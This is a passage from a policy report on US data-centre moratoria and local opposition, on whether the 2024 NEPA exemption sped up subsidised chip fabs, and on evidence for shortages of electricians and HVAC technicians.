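New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Maine had come within one House vote of passing one earlier in the year, and legislators in 14 states had proposed them, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports that the legislature passed a separate one-year halt for sites above 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 has a higher threshold of 50 MW. It pauses discretionary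 permits from the state's environmental department until another state agency finishes a general impact statement on the industry. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

According to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the order does not cover local permits, applications the state had already accepted as complete, or sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The state must also publish proposals by 12 February 2027 on connecting large loads to the grid, and Hochul plans legislation on tax incentives and who pays for infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

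A one-year pause on permits may delay a data centre by much less than a year. In the earlier illustration, permits take 9 months, construction 18 and the grid connection 36. A 12-month pause moves the permits to month 21 and the finished building to month 39. If the utility keeps working on the connection during the pause, the site opens three months late. A pause on grid connections, like the one in Texas, would delay the same site by the full length of the pause.

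### What "blocked or delayed" counts

At least 106 data centres, worth about $198 billion, were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Liu and colleagues. The 2025 figures come from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

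| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| First half of 2026, as published | 106 | $198 billion |

The dollar figures for the two quarters add up to the half-year total, but the project counts add up to 120, which is 14 more than the half-year count. Data Center Watch may have counted 14 projects in both quarters, though removing the duplicates should normally have reduced the dollar total too.

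Data Center Watch defines a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. It sets no minimum length for a delay. The Fort Worth Zoning Commission voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. Data Center Watch still counts the project as delayed because it needed further approvals and continued to face opposition.

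Most of these projects have probably not been cancelled. Fortune reports 25 cancellations in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If the 2026 cancellations are among the 75 projects that Data Center Watch counted that quarter, roughly three in ten of those projects were cancelled.

Some blocked projects also came back. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents opposed the rezoning. By August it had announced a similar one near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so it still lists the first one as blocked. That project accounts for more than three quarters of the $18 billion that the 2025 report classed as blocked. DC Blox withdrew plans for a 195,000-square-foot data centre near Richmond, Virginia, and three months later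 proposed a building a third of the size on the same site.

Nobody appears to have counted how many blocked projects moved elsewhere, so the $198 billion can't be converted into an estimate of lost computing capacity. Moving also takes time. If a county refuses a project in month 9 and the developer has to start a new 36-month grid connection elsewhere, the data centre opens in month 45 instead of month 36. A developer that already has a second site in line for power may lose very little time.

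National figures show no slowdown so far. Construction in the main markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and Atlanta overtook northern Virginia, according to Vincent (2026), an article published by the property firm *CBRE* on its market report. In May the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by six large data centre companies to $785 billion. But most sites under construction in 2026 got their zoning in earlier years, when opposition was weaker. Refusals in 2026 would reduce the number of data centres opening in 2027 and 2028.

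Data Center Watch warns against attributing data centre delays to local opposition alone, because grid capacity, finance and regulation also contribute. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that, in February 2026, up to 11 GW of the capacity due worldwide that year showed no sign of construction. The causes included power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition.

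### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Liu and colleagues count more than 40 measures that passed, including at least 17 total bans. The counts may differ because people disagree about what to include. For example, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes non-binding advisory questions as well as bans and zoning referendums.

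Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned all data centres, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 MW. That limit allows small data centres but excludes any modern AI site. Each ban covers only one town, so 17 of them may limit national capacity less than one governor could.

According to The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win*, governors have shown the most power to limit data centres on a broad scale. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, campaigned on pauses or restrictions such as renewable energy requirements. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that, of the 34 elected governors it examined, 35 per cent supported bans or moratoria and another 59 per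 cent supported regulation. Half of the Democrats and 8 per cent of the Republicans supported bans or moratoria.

Michael Thomas (2026) estimates in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* that the new governors could pause 41 per cent of the country's planned data centres. The figure is not a forecast of how many they will pause. Thomas expects pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules in many states, but not the end of the boom. He also expects fewer on-site gas plants in some states, so more data centres there would have to wait for a grid connection.

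Polls suggest that the governors have public support. In a September 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about three in five Americans said they wouldn't want a new data centre in their community. The Heatmap News figure is higher, at 71 per cent, but the two polls asked different questions. Opposition may still decide few elections. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently determines who wins, although campaigns ran hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertisements featuring data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

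### Does faster approval provoke more resistance?

Some opponents expect BAAJA to intensify the backlash. People who see the federal government weakening environmental review may turn to the powers they still have, and Lisa Frank of the campaign group Environment America says they can demand new laws or new lawmakers. The Environmental Protection Agency has added to the tension by issuing guidance that exempts power plants unconnected to the grid from some acid rain rules.

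A quick approval is worth less where elected officials can reverse it, and two local cases give this argument some support. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023 for backing a data centre, and the new board cancelled it. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported Amazon's proposal.

But these voters objected to the data centres themselves, and might have objected just as strongly after a slow review. Opposition was also growing long before BAAJA. Data Center Watch counted 142 opposition groups in its 2025 report and 843 by mid-2026, although the first count covered only 28 states. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare similar projects in places with fast and slow approvals, but no such study seems to exist.

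Supporters of faster approval can reply that people mostly resent surprises and costs. If a county decides in advance where data centres may go, how loud they may be and who pays for the grid, it can quickly approve a project that meets those rules, without shutting residents out. Many moratoria are meant to give officials time to write such rules. Tract succeeded in Buckeye after choosing a site near the airport and talking to the authorities first. DC Blox moved its building farther from homes, onto land that needed no rezoning.

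These are only two cases, and even DC Blox needed approval for its site plan. Money and promises have often failed too. Amazon's agreement with King George County did not protect it from the next board, and Data Center Watch found that residents often resist data centres despite promised jobs and tax revenue. The evidence favours setting rules before speeding up approvals, but it is too limited to show how much opposition this would prevent.

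### What developers now offer

Companies have become more conciliatory. Amazon has stopped circulating the non-disclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing its planned sites with residents. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres and not to ask for local property tax breaks. The following month Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to cover any increases in household bills that its sites cause.

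These promises, like BAAJA's higher transmission charges, deal with costs that residents would otherwise pay, but they do less about noise, heat and water. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to add benefits that people can see and connect with a project, such as paved roads, a school or a better hospital.

Some developers are suing over local refusals, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that companies have begun to win. A court can overturn an unlawful refusal, but it can't make the next county board more willing to approve a project.

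### A national moratorium

Local bans push projects towards places with weaker rules, which is one argument for a national ban. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to halt new data centres, citing electricity bills, water and the climate. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI.

A moratorium also appeals to people who worry that companies are building more powerful AI systems faster than researchers can make them safe, because slowing the supply of computing power would give researchers more time. Data centres are easier to control than software. A gigawatt site takes years to plan, shows up in satellite images and needs a large power supply, so a company could hardly build one in secret.

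However, a halt on new sites would not restrict chips already running, and companies could keep using them to train better models. They could also stockpile new chips and install them all when the halt ended. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that companies need to be held accountable in other ways. Someone whose main concern is AI safety could accept this argument and still want a moratorium until that oversight exists.

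Congress is unlikely to pass a data centre moratorium soon. Data Center Watch found that 16 per cent of the 393 congressional candidates who had won by 4 November supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Among Democrats, who won both chambers, the share was 23 per cent.

### Fast permits in exchange for safety

Governments could instead use approvals to bargain, by offering faster permits to developers that accept security or safety duties and keeping the ordinary process for those that refuse. President Biden's order of January 2025 attached conditions of this kind to leases of federal land. The Institute for Progress has proposed special zones where companies would get faster approvals and help with power if they met stricter security standards.

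Governments should ask for security measures before construction, because these measures are harder to add once the data halls are full of servers. Protecting an AI model from theft by a foreign government may require guarded buildings, vetted staff and checks on equipment. A company may willingly accept these costs in exchange for an earlier opening that it values at hundreds of millions of dollars. The government would not need a general power to regulate AI, because the company would agree to the duties as terms of a deal.

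How much a government can ask of a developer depends on how much time it can save them. If a developer is waiting for an electrical transformer, a faster permit is almost useless, so the developer has no reason to accept new duties in return. Federal agencies also have little to offer developers building on private land. States and counties have more to offer, but county planning offices have no staff who can judge whether an AI model is safe.

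Permits are also an awkward tool for regulating models. An agency grants a permit once, but a company may train many generations of models in the same building. The permit holder may be a landlord rather than the company training the models. BAAJA makes federal permits harder to change once granted, so an agency would have to write duties, and a way to update them, into the original terms. These problems are smaller for the security of the building than for the safety of the models, because walls and access controls change more slowly than models.

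### Would the building move abroad?

Critics of both approaches warn that companies would build in other countries. A local ban usually leaves a developer with other American sites, but a national moratorium would leave none. The developer's chips and the most valuable models could then end up under a government with weaker safety rules or closer ties to a rival of the United States. American officials would have less power to inspect the sites or shut them down in an emergency, and global computing capacity might hardly fall, so the moratorium could increase the risks from AI that it was meant to reduce.

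The United States could keep some of this capacity from moving abroad by refusing export licences for advanced chips, since American companies design most of them. Moving would also take time, because foreign sites need gigawatts of electricity and compete for the same turbines and transformers. A moratorium would therefore probably delay some capacity even if much of it eventually moved. Preventing the move would require export controls or agreements with other governments.

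The objection is weaker against an exchange, as long as the ordinary permit process stays open, because a company that dislikes the security duties can decline the deal and still build in the United States. The risk returns if ordinary approvals become so slow that the deal is the only practical way to build.

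## Did lifting environmental review speed up chip fabs?

In October 2024, Congress exempted most federally subsidised chip fabs from environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Their schedules are the closest available test of whether removing a review makes production start sooner. The test is rough because several fabs were already under construction before the exemption and companies changed their plans for many other reasons.

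### How quickly countries build fabs

Between 1990 and 2020, companies built about 635 fabs on new sites around the world. These took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that calculated the figure from an industry database. Japan was the fastest at 584 days and Southeast Asia the slowest at 781. The Americas, where most of the fabs were in the United States, averaged 736 days.

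The average time to build a fab in the US also rose, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell by more than half.

| Country | New fabs, 1990s | New fabs, 2010s | Average days to build, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 22 | 918 |
| China | 14 | 95 | 675 |
| Taiwan | 27 | 27 | 642 |

VerWey attributes part of the American delay to permitting, but these figures can't confirm it because they cover only the time after construction starts. By then a company normally holds the permits it needs to build, so most of the nine-month gap between the United States and Taiwan arose after the main approvals. The 918 days exclude any wait for permits before construction.

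Fab size doesn't seem to explain the gap. China built 32 fabs that could each process at least 100,000 silicon wafers a month, taking 655 days on average, while the United States built none that large. Foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of China's large advanced fabs, which suggests that location affects speed as well as the company. But locations differ not only in permits but also in wages, working hours and the experience of local builders.

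Weak demand could explain much of the gap. A company can put up the building and then wait for orders before installing the machines, and this pause looks the same in the data as slow construction. With only 22 American fabs in the 2010s, one five-year pause would add 83 days to the US average, while the same pause in China would add 19 days to the Chinese average. Three such pauses in the United States would account for most of its difference from Taiwan.

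### How subsidies brought in NEPA

Fabs on private land often needed no review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) before the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. That act provided $39 billion in grants for building and expanding chip factories. Because the grants counted as federal actions, the Department of Commerce had to review the fabs it funded. *Implementing CHIPS*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that chip companies were used to state and local permits but feared that NEPA could stall projects for over two years. It cites an estimate that each year of delay raises the cost of a large project by as much as 5 per cent, or about $1 billion for Intel's planned $20 billion investment in Ohio.

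Environmental review posed the greatest risk to companies that had already started building. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that a review could force a lengthy halt to construction at important sites. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned of long delays in December 2023, but promised to run as many steps as possible in parallel, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Raimondo Warns US Chips Push Faces Long Delays in Permit Process*.

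For several of the largest projects, the department chose the shorter environmental assessment. It agreed preliminary grant terms with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, on 8 April 2024. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) came out seven weeks later. Micron, the American memory chip maker, agreed terms on 25 April, and the draft for its fab in Boise, Idaho, followed on 10 July, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Environmental Assessment for Micron Boise ID1 Available for Public Review and Comment* (2024). The public had about a month to comment on each draft. Companies had submitted environmental information with their applications, so the work began before these dates.

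The department also wrote one assessment covering upgrades inside existing fabs nationwide. The public could comment on the draft until 9 February 2024, and officials finished it on 28 June, according to two National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pages, *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* and *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*.

Micron's project in Clay, New York, needed a full environmental impact statement. The department published its decision on 16 December 2025, just under 20 months after the preliminary terms. The impact statement took nearly as long as the industry had feared, whereas the assessments were on course to take only months.

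Lawsuits could have added to these times. Mike Schmidt, who led the CHIPS Program Office, says in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* that after his office published the draft assessments, there were clear signs that lawsuits might follow. Congress then changed the law, so nobody knows how long the reviews and any court cases would have taken.

### What Congress exempted

President Biden signed the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) on 2 October 2024. Under the act, a CHIPS grant or loan no longer triggers NEPA if the project meets any one of three conditions:

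- Work on the project began by 31 December 2024.
- The federal aid is a loan or loan guarantee.
- Federal grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost.

The act also excludes expansions on or beside a company's existing site, unless they more than double the developed area or the supporting infrastructure. According to Schmidt, the exemptions covered most of the office's projects.

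A project needs to meet only one of the conditions, so a fab that started construction early enough was exempt even if its grant was over the limit. Samsung's $4.7 billion award was over the limit, at 12.8 per cent of its expected investment in Texas, but its fab in Taylor was already under way. NIST's *TSMC Arizona* gives a grant of up to $6.6 billion towards an investment of more than $65 billion, which was close to the limit, but construction there had also started years earlier.

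A project can still require a review if it needs another federal approval. Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands in New York required a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In a briefing paper for the incoming administration, the EPA (2025) explained that the Corps would have to complete the impact statement, alone or with Commerce, even if the grant was exempt. So the act did not remove the review that was taking the longest.

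### The permits that remained

The act also left the Clean Air Act's preconstruction and operating permits in place. In 2017 President Obama's science advisers called these permits the main obstacle to prompt approval and found permitting could take 12 to 18 months for large fabs, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Fabs still needed water pollution and hazardous waste permits too. Congress had made fabs eligible for FAST-41 in August 2022, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, but that programme coordinates permits without changing their requirements.

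Oregon's air permits show how regulators can save time without dropping a standard. The state caps a site's total emissions and lets the company change its equipment as long as it stays under the cap. Intel used one of these permits to make 150 to 200 changes at its fab in Aloha without a new review for each, which VerWey says saved "hundreds of business days". Such permits help a working fab that often replaces its machines, but do little for a company waiting to build on an empty site.

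### Why companies changed their schedules

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The causes are those given by companies, officials or the press.

| Fab | First planned opening | Later date | When the plan changed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | July 2023 | Too few skilled workers to install equipment |
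| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | December 2023 | Late federal money, according to industry media |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | At least a year later | January 2024 | Uncertainty about the federal grant, among other reasons |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | February 2025 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, New York, first fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | November 2025 | Disputed |
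| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2028, as revised | 2027 | December 2025 | Demand for AI chips |

When it was time to install the chipmaking equipment at its first Arizona fab, TSMC said it could not find enough workers with the specialised skills, a problem that a quicker environmental review would not have solved. The company planned to bring some workers from Taiwan, but the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represented many workers on the site, objected. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement in which TSMC reportedly supported a training programme and the council accepted that some specialists might come from abroad. The fab has since opened and makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, according to Schmidt.

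TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022 and postponed it 13 months later, partly because it didn't know how much federal money it would get. Once orders for AI chips grew, TSMC brought the opening forward by a year. Its experience with the first fab and its agreement with the unions may have made the faster schedule possible.

NEPA had little to do with the slow arrival of federal money. The Commerce Department announced its first preliminary agreement in December 2023, 16 months after the CHIPS Act passed, and its first final award in September 2024. Todd Fisher, who ran the office's investment team, says in the same Statecraft interview that the commercial deal took by far the longest, followed by the contract. Companies wanted to know how much they would get, when, and whether a later administration could take it back. Environmental review and wage rules also took time, but only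 for some companies.

This uncertainty may have contributed to Samsung's delay in Texas. Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, before Congress passed the subsidies, and reportedly urged the government to release the money sooner. Companies that had announced projects expecting grants had a reason to slow down when the grants did not come.

Intel's four-year delay in Ohio was the longest. The company said the new date reflected its own needs and market demand, and in July 2025 it warned that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. Intel was still building the fab in June 2026. The project became harder to track in August 2025, when the government converted Intel's award into a shareholding and removed the remaining construction milestones. *Semiconductors* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, reports that Commerce now counts all six of Intel's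 subsidised projects as complete because the company has spent enough money on them.

### Micron's two sites

Micron's New York project is the best evidence that a federal review can delay a fab. Micron announced the project in October 2022 and broke ground on 16 January 2026, one month after the federal decision, which the local news site CNY Signal describes as the last permitting step. Micron also spent those years on state reviews, labour agreements, roads, and water and sewer plans, so the federal review does not account for the whole wait.

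A short delay to the decision could have delayed work at the site for longer. Micron had to finish clearing trees by 31 March to avoid the nesting season of the endangered Indiana bat, according to ConstructConnect. If the decision had come in April, Micron would have had to wait until the season ended to clear them.

It is less clear that the review delayed the opening of Micron's first fab from 2028 to 2030. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Micron said it revised the timetable after seeing how long other fabs, including TSMC's in Arizona, took to build. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that Micron changed its schedule after federal officials commented on its plans to limit environmental damage.

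Micron also decided to build more in Idaho first. It moved about $1.2 billion of its federal grant from New York to Idaho to speed up a second fab there, according to Construction Owners. GAO describes an unnamed company, probably Micron, that postponed two projects by two years to add one elsewhere that would open sooner. The New York review may have influenced this choice, since Idaho had no comparable wetlands problem. But Micron already had a campus in Idaho, which would have attracted it even if both sites had needed the same permits.

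Micron poured the first concrete for its New York fab in July 2026, more than three months ahead of schedule, according to *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026). *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) reports that the company still expected its first wafers in 2030, about four and a half years after the groundbreaking. The average for American fabs in the 2010s was 918 days, or about two and a half years. Even if the decision had come a year earlier, most of the time from approval to production would have remained.

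### A comparison with Japan

TSMC completed a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2024 and is building a more advanced one beside it. The first fab makes older kinds of chips, so it may have been easier to build than TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The Congressional Research Service also points to TSMC's good relations with Japanese partners and suppliers, and to training programmes that local authorities and colleges set up for the new fabs.

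Japan also paid its subsidies with less negotiation. When Schmidt asked TSMC's main lawyer how the American contract compared with the Japanese one, the lawyer replied, "We don't have a contract with Japan." The company submitted proof of its investment and received the money. Schmidt suspects this account understates the complexity of the Japanese system. The Kumamoto fab differs from the Arizona one in subsidies, suppliers and type of chip as well as approvals, so we can't tell from one fast fab how much time its permitting saved.

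Labour disputes can stop work on fabs in Asia too. Micron stopped work on a cleanroom in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in mid-October 2026 during a dispute with the local union, and three weeks later it had no date for restarting (Han, 2026, *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute*).

### What the exemption achieved

None of the schedule changes in the table shows a fab opening earlier because of the exemption. TSMC and Samsung announced three of the delays before Congress passed the exemption. Intel's delay came afterwards, when the company lacked customers, and Micron's New York project still needed an environmental review. Only one fab's opening date moved earlier, because customers wanted more AI chips.

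The condition on start dates could at most prevent an interruption at fabs already under construction, or encourage a company to start a nearly ready project before the end of 2024. Senator Kelly's office gave preventing interruptions as a main reason for the law. Its summary, *Building Chips in America Act*, warned that NEPA threatened to delay fabs that already had their environmental permits and were under construction.

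Preventing interruptions can be worthwhile even if the benefit is hard to see in the results. If each fab had a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit that would stop work for a year, removing that risk would save 1.2 months per fab on average, but nine out of ten fabs would open on the same day as before. Nobody could detect a benefit of that size in a handful of projects with delays of one to four years.

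The exemption may have had a clearer effect on the grants. Of the 19 companies with final awards by January 2025, 18 received them in the nine weeks from 15 November 2024, soon after the act passed. Without the exemption, officials might have had to finish some environmental assessments first. But the Biden administration was about to leave office, and Raimondo was already meeting the team every week to push the deals through, so it is hard to tell how much the exemption helped.

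Earlier grants did not necessarily mean earlier construction. Fisher says the office encouraged companies to start building before they had their awards, so they wouldn't lose time. An earlier award would help most where a company was delaying work until it knew the terms, as TSMC partly did with its second fab.

GAO's figures show fairly good progress since then, but they don't show what effect the exemption had. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, about half of them by the expected date and all by the contractual deadline. Another nine were past their expected date. Companies agreed these milestones after many of the early delays, so a project could be on time under its contract and still be years behind the schedule it first announced.

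A better test would compare similar fabs with and without the exemption. Micron's sites come closest, because both were memory fabs built by the same company under the same subsidy programme, but even that comparison is unreliable because Micron already had a campus in Idaho. The evidence suggests that the exemption removed a risk of delay and may have helped the government finalise grants, but that workers, customers and money explain most of the known changes in opening dates.

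### Pollution and public scrutiny

Environmental groups opposed the exemption because fabs use large amounts of hazardous chemicals, including PFAS, known as "forever chemicals" because they break down very slowly. The American chip industry released, disposed of or recycled 3.8 million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024). That was more than twice the figure for breweries but less than the 6.8 million pounds from the computer and electronics sector.

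The critics mainly worried about losing information and a chance to influence projects. Harry Manin of the Sierra Club said that without a full review it is hard to know what protections a project needs. Communities might then have to rely on promises in the grant contracts, and Judith Barish of CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, said the government did not always ask for them.

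The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that its members had complied with environmental rules for decades, and that NEPA reviews could take years "without providing significant additional environmental benefits". A White House spokesman said fabs would still have to meet federal requirements on air, water and endangered species. The draft assessments for Micron in Boise and for Intel and TSMC in Arizona found that the environmental effects would be minor or insignificant if the companies followed good practice, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. community groups want more rigorous environmental reviews of proposed semiconductor facilities*. Community groups objected that the drafts relied on assumptions and lacked transparency.

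The exemption did not relax any pollution limit, as the industry says. But a permit covers only the pollutants and activities that the law behind it regulates, while a NEPA review can examine a project's effects together. The public can also comment on that review before the government commits its money.

Micron's New York project went through a full review, and people and organisations submitted more than 600 comments on the draft, many of them asking for enforceable promises from the company, according to Jobs to Move America's *Over 600 Comments Submitted to Federal, Local Agencies on Micron’s Environmental Impact*. Some of the toughest scrutiny, however, came through the wetlands permit. In August 2024 the EPA told the Corps that the project would have "substantial and unacceptable impacts" on important waters and asked for better plans to avoid or offset the damage. That objection rested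 on the Clean Water Act, so exempting the project from NEPA would not have removed it.

The dispute continued after the review. In January 2026, Neighbors for a Better Micron, a residents' group, and Jobs to Move America, a labour organisation, asked a state court to annul the county development agency's approval of the impact statement (*Verified Petition*, 2026). They sued under New York law, so neither the chip exemption nor BAAJA's limits on NEPA lawsuits would block their case. Micron still poured its first concrete six months later.

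## Is there a shortage of electricians and HVAC technicians?

TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers for the late opening of its first Arizona fab, and technology companies now make similar complaints about data centres. Some towns clearly have too few electricians for everything people want to build there. The evidence for a national shortage is weaker, and several of the most quoted figures do not measure a shortage. There is less evidence about HVAC technicians.

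### What each trade does

Electricians install the equipment that carries power through a data centre, from the substation to the cables at every rack of computers. *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*, an article from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), lists the tasks as pulling wire, bending conduit (the pipe that protects cables) and building panels and substations. Electricians do the same work in offices and factories, but a data centre needs far more of it and developers want it done sooner.

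Electricians also help test the equipment before a site opens, such as by checking a new transformer for hot spots. A much smaller crew maintains the site afterwards. *AI is great if you're an electrician* (Snow, 2026) reports that the largest projects can need up to 4,000 workers at the peak of construction, while the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is required to create at least 57 permanent full-time jobs. Work on a large campus can still last for years, because companies replace equipment in the first buildings while electricians are wiring the later ones.

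Several trades install a data centre's cooling. HVAC technicians install and maintain the chillers and fans, pipefitters install the pipes that carry chilled water or another coolant, and plumbers connect the water supply and drains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts plumbers and pipefitters as one occupation, separate from HVAC technicians. Many AI data centres now cool their chips with liquid, which needs more pipework than air cooling. A count of HVAC technicians therefore leaves out many of the people who install the cooling.

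### Why electrical work costs so much

Between 45 and 70 per cent of a data centre's construction budget goes to the electrical subcontractor, according to *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article by the electrical workers' union IBEW. Newspapers and trade magazines often repeat this estimate. It seems to come from two people quoted in an earlier IBEW article: Paul Mella, then chief executive of the electrical contractor Dynalectric D.C., and Ron Rockwood, president of the developer Sabey Data Centers. They said the share varied with the design. Both knew the industry well, but neither was independent of the union. Mella was a long-standing member, and one of the union's pension plans owned part of Sabey.

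A high share is plausible because a data centre differs from a plain warehouse mainly in its equipment for delivering uninterrupted power. One building in Chicago has three separate power feeds and about 50 generators. Kenny Mullins, who leads the union's Atlanta branch, said data centres contain everything found on a grid except the power plants.

The estimate is a share of spending rather than labour, and an electrical subcontractor's bill normally includes cables and equipment as well as wages. Meta expected 5,000 construction jobs at its site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and the union was wondering how to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for it. That many electricians would make up 20 to 40 per cent of the workforce.

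### Figures that do not measure a shortage

About 821,000 electricians worked in the United States in 2025. The table gives the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for the main trades. The total for all jobs comes from the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026).

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected new jobs by 2035 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 75,900 | 9.2% |
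| HVAC technicians | 440,900 | 48,200 | 10.9% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 510,600 | 34,500 | 6.8% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 5.9 million | 3.5% |

The 2024–34 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* projected around 81,000 openings a year, which Snow misreports as a projected shortage. The bureau defines openings as new jobs plus workers leaving the occupation. It projected that employment would grow by 77,400 over the decade, or fewer than 8,000 jobs a year, so about nine in ten openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation. The projection also assumed that employers would fill the openings, since employment could not grow otherwise. The latest edition lowers the figure to 72,700 openings a year.

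Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that the construction industry must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and another 456,000 in 2027. These figures cover all of construction, including roofers, carpenters and labourers. They come from a model that converts forecasts of construction spending into a number of workers, so they will be too high if spending falls short of the forecasts. They are also estimates of the hiring needed, so if the industry attracts that many workers, there will be no gap.

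*A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026) cites projections that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade, about four times the total growth the bureau projects for the trade. The bureau may be too cautious, because it generally adjusts for new technologies only when it has convincing evidence of a long-term change. It also advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of its projections than on the exact numbers. The higher figure depends on companies building as much as they have announced, and they have already cancelled or postponed some projects.

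### How to test for a shortage

Economists usually say a trade has a shortage when employers want to hire more workers at the current wage than are willing to work for it. Employers then raise wages, which attracts workers and leads some customers to postpone or cancel projects. A shortage can last if wages are slow to rise or if new workers need years of training. An employer who complains of a shortage may simply be unwilling to pay the higher wage, so economists look for other signs.

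**Wages.** Electricians' pay rose more slowly than other people's in the latest national figures, whereas a shortage should make it rise faster. The table compares the bureau's median wages, which half of the workers earned more than and half earned less than. The 2025 figure for HVAC technicians is also in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 49-9021.00*.

| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Rise |
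|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| HVAC technicians | $59,810 | $61,010 | 2.0% |
| All workers | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

These figures are evidence against a national shortage in either trade, but they might not show a recent one. They end in May 2025, and the bureau collects the underlying data over three years, so a sudden rise in pay takes time to appear. Hiring many low-paid apprentices can also hold down the median, even if every worker gets a raise.

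Pay on data centre projects is clearly higher. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025) describes the premium, and *Data Center Surge Beckons Electrical Workers* (O’Mara, 2026) puts it at 25 to 30 per cent for specialised and technical staff, with sign-on bonuses and housing on some projects. Some of the extra pay may compensate for long hours, travel and specialised skills, which would cost more even without a shortage.

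The share of construction jobs that were unfilled rose from 2.4 to 3.0 per cent between April 2025 and April 2026, according to Allen in *Where the Data Center Boom Could Strain the Skilled Trades*. Allen runs Grace Technologies, which sells electrical safety products. The increase suggests that employers were finding it harder to hire, but the figures cover the whole industry, and most construction workers are not electricians.

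At the same time, an average of about 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in 2025, according to ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), a consultancy's magazine article. Electricians can still be scarce, because an unemployed roofer in Ohio can't wire a switchgear room in Texas. According to the article, the hardest people to find are superintendents, managers who oversee the final testing, and people who coordinate the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work. If so, a project could have enough electricians and still fall behind because it has nobody to organise them.

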